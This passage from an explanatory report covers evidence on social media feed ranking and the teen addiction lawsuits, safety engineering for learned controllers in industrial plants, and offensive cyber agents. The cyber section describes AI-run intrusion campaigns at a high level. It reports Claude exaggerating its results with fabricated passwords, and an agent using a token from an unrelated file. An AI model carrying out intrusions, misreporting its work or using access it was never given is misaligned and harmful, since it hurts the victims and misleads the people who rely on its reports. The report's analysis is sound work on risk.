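The evidence is also mixed on whether platforms benefit from hostility. Milli and colleagues found that a system built to increase engagement selected more hostile tweets. But Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, and that ranking them lower had no significant effect on how much people used X or how often they shared or liked posts. If that result holds up, platforms could reduce hostility with little loss of engagement. However, the small differences Piccardi and colleagues observed were mostly decreases in engagement, and even a small decrease could matter to a company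 that depends on advertising.

#### What short experiments can't detect

An effect can be too small for an experiment to detect and still matter across a whole platform. Gauthier and colleagues' estimate for Republican policy priorities had a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 8.7 percentage points. Their experiment would usually have missed a true effect of one point, but an effect of that size would change the priorities of 500,000 people on a platform with 50 million users.

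Some effects may also take longer than a few weeks to appear. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests this could be why views on current issues changed while party loyalty did not.

Other effects depend on everyone using the same system. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, everyone else keeps writing posts for the old ranking. If a platform stopped rewarding angry replies for all its users, politicians and journalists might write differently, and even people with chronological feeds would notice the change in posts. Experiments that assign individuals to different feeds can't measure this effect.

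A feed that made one user in a thousand seriously ill would barely change the average well-being of 5,000 participants. All four studies are also about politics and adults, so they provide little evidence on whether platforms' design harms children, the issue that has brought them into court.

### The dispute over minors and addictive design

Thousands of lawsuits in the United States accuse Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, of deliberately making their platforms addictive to children. The families, school districts and governments suing blame this for anxiety, depression and suicide. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that two of the plaintiffs, aged 16 and 18, said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at around 9. They blamed their compulsive use on features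 such as autoplay, which starts the next video without a click, and infinite scroll, which makes the feed endless. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people and say they have taken steps to make the platforms safe.

#### The evidence on each side

The experiments support part of the plaintiffs' argument. Ranking makes people use a platform more. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, switching it on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues' results suggest that people don't necessarily value what keeps them there. Gauthier and colleagues also cite substantial evidence that internet access and social media in general have important negative effects.

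But more use isn't the same as addiction, and neither proves that a feed causes depression. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being when they switched X's ranking on or off. This is only modest support for the companies being sued, because the study followed adults for seven weeks and both groups could still scroll without end. Techdirt's opinion piece *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise That* (2026) argues that experts have repeatedly rejected the science behind the lawsuits.

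Much of the dispute is about the direction of cause and effect. Teenagers who spend five hours a day on Instagram may be unhappier than others because of the app, but unhappy teenagers may also have fewer reasons to put their phones down. A study that only compares heavy and light users will find the same pattern either way.

Even if a platform causes harm, it is unclear which part is responsible. Ranking selects the posts, autoplay and infinite scroll keep them coming, and other users write them. This matters legally because Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs therefore sued over the design. Techdirt objects that their lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's content as product defects. The objection has some force, since how addictive an endless feed is depends partly on what the posts contain.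 Still, the company chooses to make the feed endless, and it could show teenagers the same posts with a stopping point.

An experiment could settle much of this by randomly giving some teenagers a feed without autoplay, infinite scroll or ranking for a school year. The companies could run one easily, but outsiders would struggle. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from New York University's CSMaP research centre, notes that real-world tests of a platform's features generally need the platform's cooperation, which is rare. Piccardi and colleagues avoided that need by using a browser extension, but it worked only on desktop computers, and teenagers mostly use phones.

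#### The US trials

In March 2026, in the first of these cases to reach a jury, Los Angeles jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

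The Los Angeles test cases have not produced a second verdict. The next two teenagers the court had selected for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district due for trial settled with all the companies. A second Los Angeles trial began in late October with the two plaintiffs who had started using YouTube very young. They had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with one of them days before the trial and with the other just after jury selection began. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026) reports that on 2 November the plaintiffs' lawyers announced a settlement with Snap, the only remaining defendant.

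The largest agreement came in a separate case that US states brought against Meta. In August, just over a week into the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger protections for children to Facebook and Instagram, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen* (2026). The agreement settled claims by 47 states. Claims Journal puts the value of Meta's settlements with states and territories at up to $18 billion.

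These sums show that the companies take the legal risk seriously, but they are weak evidence about the harm. A company may settle a case it expects to win if losing would encourage thousands of other lawsuits. Settlements also leave juries fewer chances to decide disputed questions about cause. The March jury did weigh evidence, but only about one woman, and the verdict is under appeal.

#### The EU proceedings

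The European Union has addressed the same problem mainly through its platform law, the Digital Services Act, rather than its AI Act. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to children and to users' mental well-being. This suits a harm spread thinly over many people better than a lawsuit does, because the regulator doesn't have to prove that a feed made a particular teenager ill. But the regulator still has to judge how serious the risk is, using the same incomplete research.

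The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta in May 2024, in both cases partly over addictive design and the protection of minors. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok has the right to respond before the Commission makes a final decision. If that decision goes against it, the company can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

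The Act also requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest this option may protect people less than lawmakers hoped. About three-quarters of their participants were using the ranked feed, which was X's default, and those who left it kept following the accounts they had found there.

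## Industrial control systems: from sensor reading to physical action

A ranking system changes what people see, and nothing more happens until somebody reacts. In a factory or power station, the software's output moves a valve, a pump or a motor. Engineers call equipment of this kind operational technology (OT). Most of it works as a loop with four parts:

- A sensor measures the process, for example the water level in a tank.
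- A controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and works out a response.
- An actuator, such as a motorised valve, carries out the response.
- The plant, meaning the physical process itself, changes, and the sensor measures the result.

A very simple controller for the tank's inlet valve could use this formula:

valve opening = normal opening + gain × (target level − measured level)

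If the normal opening is 40%, the gain is 50 percentage points per metre and the target is 2 metres, a reading of 1.8 metres opens the valve to 50%. Most industrial controllers use a refinement of this called PID control, which also accounts for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. Engineers can work out on paper how such a formula will respond to any reading.

The formula can still cause an accident even when the controller calculates it correctly. If the sensor sticks at 1.8 metres, the valve stays at 50% and the tank eventually overflows.

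PocketOS recovered its database because a copy existed, but if a vessel bursts or toxic gas escapes, people can repair the plant and still can't undo the injuries. They may also have no time to intervene. A steam turbine that suddenly loses its electrical load can reach a dangerous speed within seconds, so an automatic system has to cut off the steam.

### Where a learned model fits into the loop

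A learned controller replaces some of the engineers' formulas with a model trained on data. Developers often train the model with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and gets a score for the results.

The model can occupy three positions. In the first, it recommends an action and an operator decides whether to carry it out. In the second, it changes the set points, and conventional controllers adjust the equipment to meet them. For example, it might lower the target temperature of the cooling water and leave a PID controller to adjust the pumps. In the third, it drives the actuators directly.

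An operator who carries out a model's advice can catch an error before it takes effect. If the model changes set points or moves valves itself, the chance of catching an error (c in the formula for expected harm) will be low without some other safeguard. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies in seven countries, advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

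### Complex interaction and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies are bound to have occasional "system accidents", in which several small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw. He attributed these accidents to the combination of complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in unplanned ways that operators can't see or quickly understand, and tight coupling, in which steps follow each other with so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, since everybody can see where it has jammed. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem there can usually wait a few days. Perrow put chemical plants among the systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

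The Japanese company ENEOS Materials has a plant in Yokkaichi that purifies butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. A learned model has controlled one of the plant's distillation towers for over four years. The tower runs partly on waste heat, so a change in the process that supplies the heat also changes the temperature in the tower. The feed's composition varies from day to day, and the tower's two main valves have to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much heat as possible.

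Coupling is looser than one might expect. Operators used to adjust those valves about every 15 minutes, which suggests that a poor setting normally took a while to do harm. But coupling can tighten suddenly. In November 2019 a pipe burst at another butadiene plant, in Port Neches, Texas, and the escaping vapour exploded about two minutes later. The US Chemical Safety Board traced the rupture to a pump that had been out of service for months. Butadiene had stopped flowing in the pipe leading to the pump, and a solid polymer grew there until the pipe ruptured. AI had no part in the accident, but it shows that a hazard few operators would expect can destroy a plant.

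A learned controller can make both conditions worse. CISA lists added complexity among the risks of AI in plants, along with cascading failures caused by "tighter coupling of actions". Optimisation can also reduce slack. For example, a controller that saves steam by running a tower closer to its limits leaves less time to react when something goes wrong.

Perrow's theory is hard to test because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure complexity or coupling. Other sociologists have pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. Still, complexity and coupling are useful for deciding where to install a learned controller first. Most deployments with published details are in slow processes.

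### Google's cooling systems and their successors

In an early case, Google and its AI lab DeepMind built a system in 2016 that recommended ways to cool Google's data centres with less energy. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so by 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the combination predicted to use the least energy within its safety constraints (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

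The engineers built eight safety mechanisms around the system. The system discarded actions if it was uncertain about their effects. It checked the remaining actions against the operators' list of limits, and the data centre's own control system checked the instructions again. If the AI broke a constraint, the plant moved smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also switch back to conventional rules at any time.

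Gamble and Gao reported energy savings of around 30% compared with past performance. They had kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

Later results were more modest. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method for a university campus and for a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They alternated daily between the learned controller and each site's conventional one, which is a fairer test than a comparison with earlier years, when the weather or equipment may have differed. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

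The software could guarantee that the set points it chose stayed within fixed ranges, but not that the resulting water temperature stayed within its limits, because that also depended on the weather and on how many people were in the building. Luo and colleagues therefore trained the model to predict 24 such measurements and rejected any action predicted to break a limit, which works only if the predictions are right. As a further check, the building's own management system could modify an action before passing it on.

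*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as reinforcement learning but excludes Google's data centres, because it found no primary source proving that the controller there used reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, call the two algorithms similar. Google has also used predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the cooling system, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) credits that method with a 17.9% cut in costs. This classification makes little difference to the harm profile, since a bad set point warms the servers equally whichever algorithm chose it.

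*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a learned controller that runs the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network includes two small gas-fired power units, a boiler and a heat store. Every three minutes, the controller chooses one of three settings for each of these four devices, so it has only 81 possible combinations. It can't switch off a power unit that has run for less than three hours.

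While the factory is in production, the water in the middle of the buffer tank has to stay between 45°C and 85°C. If it leaves that range, the conventional rule-based controller takes over until the temperature recovers. Conventional software also continues to run the individual pumps and valves. With these arrangements, the network ran stably, but the learned controller did significantly worse than it had in simulation. The simulator's totals for electricity and gas were off by 5% to 6% over two days, even after the engineers had calibrated it with real data. Lademann and colleagues note that most studies test such controllers only in simulation.

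All of these systems heat or cool water, and their worst likely failures are overheated servers, uncomfortable tenants and delayed production. Similar algorithms now run processes that involve flammable or toxic chemicals.

### Learned control of a chemical plant and a gas plant

At the ENEOS plant, the learned model sets valves directly. Yokogawa (2023), the Japanese automation company that developed the model with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, calls it the first reinforcement learning system that a company formally adopted to control a plant directly.

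Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how ENEOS introduced the model. Engineers trained it in a simulator built from plant data and studied its choices. If they couldn't explain its behaviour, they went back to training. For the next six months, the model only recommended settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted. It then controlled the plant for 35 days in January and February 2022. Operators never had to take over, and all the product met its specification.

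The model works within rule-based limits. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that block or stop a dangerous action) stayed active, and operators can switch the model off. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The company kept conventional controllers wherever they worked well.

In the first year, the model used about 40% less steam than manual control. According to Sakura, it has now run for more than four years without any model-related problems. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one tower, Yokogawa sponsored the article, and neither company has published the operating records.

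The most ambitious recent deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several learned controllers work together to run acid gas removal, which strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Hydrogen sulphide can kill within minutes at high concentrations, so a failure could do much more harm than in a data centre. The controllers trained in a simulator and took over sections of the process in three phases. They rely on the plant's existing safety functions. Yokogawa's initial figures show reductions of 10% to 15% in the use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% in electricity.

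Those figures come from a vendor, at an early stage of evaluation. They also measure efficiency rather than safety, and a controller that saves steam for years can still be dangerous in rare conditions.

### Why testing alone can't establish safety

IEC 61508, a standard published by the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) that limit how often a safety function may fail. The table gives the permitted rates for functions that work continuously or that a plant needs more than once a year. These rates cover only dangerous failures, such as a valve staying open when it should close, which could kill someone. They exclude nuisances such as a valve closing when it didn't need to.

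| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

The last column follows from a short calculation. If a controller has a constant rate of dangerous failures, λ, the chance that it runs for t hours without one is:

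chance of no failure = e^(−λt)

A controller at the upper limit of SIL 1 fails dangerously once every 100,000 hours on average, or about once in 11 years. It would get through a one-year test without a failure 92% of the time, so a clean year is almost no evidence that it is any better than that. To be 95% confident, engineers need a test so long that a controller at the limit would pass it only 5% of the time:

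e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For SIL 1, that is 300,000 hours, or 34 years. Each higher level multiplies the time by ten, and one dangerous failure during the test extends it further.

ENEOS hasn't claimed a SIL for its model, but the same calculation applies to its four-year record, which is about 35,000 hours. If the model had no dangerous failures in that time, engineers could be 95% confident only that its dangerous failure rate was below about one every 16 months. The highest rate SIL 1 allows is almost nine times lower.

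#### Ways to shorten the test

In principle, a company could complete the SIL 1 test in under two weeks by running 1,000 identical controllers in 1,000 identical plants. But plants differ, and a two-week test in spring would show little about how a controller handles a heatwave or a worn pump. Simulated plants are cheaper, but they all share the simulator's mistakes, and the gap that Lademann and colleagues report suggests that those mistakes can be large.

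Retraining also makes it harder to show that a controller is safe. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day with the latest data, so the building's controller kept changing slightly. An earlier version's record is evidence that the new version is safe only if retraining never introduces a dangerous error, and proving that would need more evidence. But without retraining, a model becomes less accurate as equipment wears and raw materials change, which CISA calls drift.

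The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, as Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993, so engineers rely on evidence from the design as well as from tests. They write down what the program must do, check the code against that specification and, in some cases, prove mathematically that the two match. A neural network has no line of code that states when to close the valve, so reviewers have much less to check. The CISA guidance warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

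### Independent shutdown systems

A plant can be safe even if its controller meets none of these levels, as long as a separate system stops the process before it becomes dangerous. This system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and follows a simple rule, such as cutting off the heat if the pressure exceeds 12 bar.

Shutdown systems often have nothing to do for years, so IEC 61508 rates them differently, by how often they fail when needed. At SIL 2, a shutdown system may fail at most once in 100 demands. The rate of accidents is then:

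accidents = dangerous errors by the controller × chance that the shutdown fails

Suppose a learned controller pushes its process into a dangerous state once in ten years. With a SIL 2 shutdown system, an accident would follow at most about once in 1,000 years. Engineers could not demonstrate an accident rate that low by testing the controller, but they can test the shutdown system's parts and review its few rules.

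Most of the safety in this example comes from the deployment context. A model that made a dangerous error only once in 20 years would halve the accident rate, while removing the shutdown system would multiply the rate by at least 100.

The multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. If they share a pressure sensor and it sticks at 8 bar, the controller keeps heating and the shutdown system doesn't react. Perrow also warned that safeguards can contribute to accidents, because each one adds parts that may interact in unexpected ways. That is a reason to keep a shutdown system simple and separate, but most plants with dangerous processes would be far worse off without one.

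### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner show what can happen when automation acts on a bad reading. The software, called MCAS, followed fixed rules and didn't use machine learning. Boeing added it because larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. If a sensor on the nose showed the aircraft at too high an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

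The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave readings about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and the crash killed 157 people.

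Boeing relied on the pilots as the safeguard, assuming that they would recognise the problem and respond within four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. The Lion Air crew had a harder task, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual. The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the tail's electric motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail by hand.

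Boeing's changes to MCAS mostly limited what the software can do. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and it can't push the nose down further than the pilots can pull it back up.

Learned controllers have the same sensor problem. A more capable model wouldn't have helped much if its only evidence about the angle had been the faulty sensor, though one that also used airspeed and altitude might have detected that the readings conflicted. The crashes also show the danger of counting people as a safeguard without measuring how quickly they respond in realistic conditions.

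Some of the MCAS case doesn't apply to industrial plants run by learned controllers. Most plants can stop, while an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. MCAS also followed written rules, so investigators could work out exactly why it had acted, and Boeing could change those rules. After an accident with a learned controller, engineers might reconstruct what it did without being able to explain why or be sure that retraining had removed the fault.

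### How much harm is on record

There appear to be no publicly documented deaths, injuries, explosions or toxic releases caused by a learned controller in an industrial plant. The AI Incident Database includes a 2015 case in which a robot crushed a worker at a Volkswagen factory in Germany, but that was a conventional robot following its program.

The absence of recorded accidents could mean that learned controllers are safe, that few plants use them, or that companies don't report the harm. Rare use is probably the main reason. ENEOS formally adopted its controller only in 2023, and few accounts of direct control in working plants have been published. An empty record is also weak evidence of safety, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 100 plants had each used a learned controller for two years, and each controller made a dangerous error once every ten years on average. Together they would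 have made about 20 dangerous errors. If shutdown systems had stopped 99% of them, the expected number of accidents would be 0.2, so the record would most likely be empty even though the controllers were mediocre.

The 20 errors would be useful evidence, but outsiders would seldom hear of them. When a shutdown system works, the plant loses some production and an engineer writes an internal report. Journalists don't usually cover these shutdowns, so the errors usually don't reach an incident database.

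A fatal explosion would be much harder to hide, since many countries require companies to report one and investigators examine the control system. They might still miss the controller's role, because, as CISA warns, errors are harder to diagnose when AI is hard to explain. Even so, learned controllers have probably caused few, if any, major disasters. This reflects how rarely companies use them and how well they guard them more than how reliable the models are.

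### Official guidance and language models in control rooms

The CISA guidance, published on 3 December 2025, recommends much of what the better deployments already do. It advises operators to ask first whether they need AI at all, then to test any system away from the live plant. It also advises them to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, set thresholds at which the plant reverts to conventional control, and plan for the ways the AI could fail. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without a permanent connection back. Even if it makes errors, an AI system that only receives data can't move a valve, and an attacker who takes it over gains no route into the plant.

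The guidance is voluntary and does not seem to have been revised. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is law, and it classes AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and five of its partners released separate guidance on agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*.

Keeping a human in the loop is harder for fast processes. A person can approve a new set point for a cooling system every five minutes but can't approve each correction to a turbine. For such processes, the practical choice is between conventional control and a learned controller operating within automatic limits that people set.

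The December guidance is strictest about large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They can produce plausible but false readings or explanations, and their answers to the same question usually vary. According to CISA, companies typically use them in the business layers of an industrial network, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The models closer to the equipment are mostly predictive models trained on measurements to detect unusual vibrations or estimate when a part will wear out.

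Vendors are now bringing agents into control rooms, though not all of them are built on language models. In June 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a platform whose agents make recommendations and can also act on an operator's behalf when something abnormal happens. The company demonstrated it at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. In several pilots, the platform predicted problems an average of five to ten minutes before an alarm. Honeywell's announcement doesn't mention language models. It also doesn't report how many predictions were false, which matters because false alarms distract operators and may lead them to ignore real ones.

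In September, the company ControlRooms launched a troubleshooting system. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* describes four agents that help staff find and resolve faults. The agents detect faults using models that learn the normal relationships between thousands of measurements in a plant. The system is not evidence that a language model is operating valves anywhere.

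Advice from a language model could still cause physical harm if an operator followed it. An operator who asks why the pressure is rising and gets a convincing but wrong answer may adjust the wrong valve and lose time needed to fix the actual problem. A shutdown system that works independently of both the operator and the model would limit the damage.

Honeywell presents its agents partly as a way to compensate for experienced operators retiring, and expects the agents to help newcomers run a plant as well as veterans do. The CISA guidance warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills staff need when it fails, in addition to the automation complacency that affects anyone who watches a reliable machine. Both could be right, since a newcomer with an agent may do better on an ordinary day than one without, but not know how to run the plant when the agent stops.

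*New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, a 2026 article from The IT Nerd, describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisation could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Attacks as well as accidents can disable automation, and *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that attackers already use AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers. Manual control is therefore a weak fallback for most of these organisations in a long outage, so they need a conventional automatic controller that can take over from the learned one.

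## Offensive cyber agents: from goal to intrusion

An offensive cyber agent is meant to break into computers that nobody has connected it to, whereas a learned controller in a chemical plant can move only the valves that engineers have connected to it.

The agent works in a loop. A person gives it a goal, such as obtaining a company's customer records. The agent makes a plan, carries out a step with one of its tools, reads what the target's computers send back, and revises the plan. It continues until it reaches the goal, gives up or gets locked out. Security agencies call the software that runs this loop an agentic offensive framework. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) points out that one framework can run the loop against many targets at once.

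Attackers used automated scripts long before AI agents existed, but a conventional script tries a fixed list of steps, and if a target has an unusual setup, it fails and moves on. An agent can read the error message and try something else. Italy's computer security response team found that agents adapted within seconds, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). However, if an agent misreads a reply, it may spend hours on a dead end or report a success that never happened.

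### Access that the agent takes for itself

A shop can withdraw its agent's login if the agent makes too many mistakes. An attacker has no reason to do that, and an offensive agent doesn't depend on its operator for logins. It starts with little more than an internet connection and normally gains access as it works, since a password from one computer may open several others. The PocketOS agent did something similar by accident when it used a token from an unrelated file.

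The permissions that limit the damage from an offensive cyber agent are the ones its target has set up. A company where each password opens only one system will lose less to the same agent than a company with one password for everything.

The formula for expected harm, H = n × p × (1 − c) × L, still applies, but p is now the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, so a more capable model raises it instead of lowering it. The chance of catching a harmful action in time, c, now depends on the defender, because anyone checking the agent's work for the attacker wants the attack to succeed.

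### An espionage campaign with human approval

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

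Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one sequence Anthropic outlines, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, and human review and approval took 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours working through a victim's database, and a person took 5 to 20 minutes to decide what to steal. On Feng and colleagues' scale, these operators were approvers, which is the user's role at level 4.

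The percentages measure effort, but the people's share included choosing whom to attack and what to take, which determined much of the harm. They also had to check Claude's results, because it frequently overstated them, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. Anthropic regarded these fabrications as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, so the same tendency that puts fake cases into legal briefs gave the victims some protection here.

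The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign a risk score of 100, although the group used only about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. The software around the model set the campaign apart by letting Claude link the stages of an attack. Autonomy therefore mattered more than any new hacking skill, although that software would have been useless with a model too weak to carry out the individual steps.

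### From simple prompts to unattended attacks

Google's 2026 threat reports describe attackers adopting more autonomous AI in stages. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use. By September, attackers had moved from basic chatbots to more autonomous systems, as Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* recounts. In one case, agents took over a cloud computing resource, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

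Google Threat Intelligence Group reports in its November edition that attackers have crossed "a significant threshold". Google's analysts believe they have found the first attack that AI ran from start to finish without a human in the loop. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system, which the analysts call exploit_agent. It monitors security updates to widely used software, works out which flaw each update fixes, and attacks computers that don't have the update yet. Comments in its code were in Russian, and data on its server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

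The system's operator was at most an observer, the user's role at level 5, though somebody still built the system and started it. Knowing that the intrusion was fully automated helps little in judging how much harm followed. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google found victims' data on the server but did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into.

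Most attackers haven't gone that far. In its 2026 misuse report, Anthropic found that the method used in the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. AI directed or carried out most of these operations, but people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

### What governments have reported

In late November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption, according to The Hacker News. The attacks also hit small and medium-sized companies.

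The FBI's public warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes a shift towards "largely automated" attacks. Since at least October, attackers had used AI in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that the wording follows an order from the Trump administration.

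The FBI named no victims or culprits and gave no count of incidents. CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators, but it did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

Much of the FBI's warning concerns ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. ARTEX came out in July 2026, and criminals and spies adopted it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but people had already copied it. The Hacker News reported a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of these panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers. The tool's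 spread after its removal shows that a developer can do little to change the deployment context of software that is already public.

#### Why the success rates differ

Attackers succeeded in four of the five Swiss cases but in only a handful of about 30 in the 2025 campaign. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described a campaign in which a China-based group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them.

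Four out of five is probably far above the true success rate in Switzerland. The Swiss cases came from organisations that had noticed an attack and volunteered the information, and a company is much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The Swiss count also leaves out any undetected intrusions, and spies try hard to remain undetected. Anthropic could watch the attackers' side of the 2025 campaign, including failed attempts, so the agents in Switzerland weren't necessarily better.

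#### Who gets hurt

Attackers who take control of an organisation's network often harm other people and organisations too. In one operation that Anthropic disrupted, attackers took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. In another, the attackers broke into a software provider and used its systems to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records.

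Theft is also harder to reverse than deletion, because a backup doesn't help someone whose identity number is for sale. The passenger or citizen usually had no say in the system that failed to protect the record, and may never learn who has it.

### What autonomy changed

The most visible change was in speed. Microsoft attributed one set of attacks in October 2026 to a group aligned with the Chinese state. The Hacker News recounts that in several of them, the group went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. A security team that reviews its alerts every morning would have been too late to stop them. The group's agents also tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations, which illustrates the change in scale.

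Lower cost may matter more in the long run, because it affects who becomes a target. A profit-seeking attacker has a reason to try when:

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small firm's data would earn a thief £5,000 and that one attempt in 100 succeeds. An attempt is worth £50 on average. A day of a skilled hacker's time costs more than that, so the firm is fairly safe, even with poor defences. If an agent can make the attempt for £5, the thief gains £45 on average, so the firm becomes worth attacking even though its defences are no worse. The thief can also try thousands of similar firms.

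Anthropic describes the same change in practice. A politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Google found that some criminals avoid paying for AI by running it on companies' cloud accounts, and Matthews reports that some of those companies faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day.

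### What autonomy did not change

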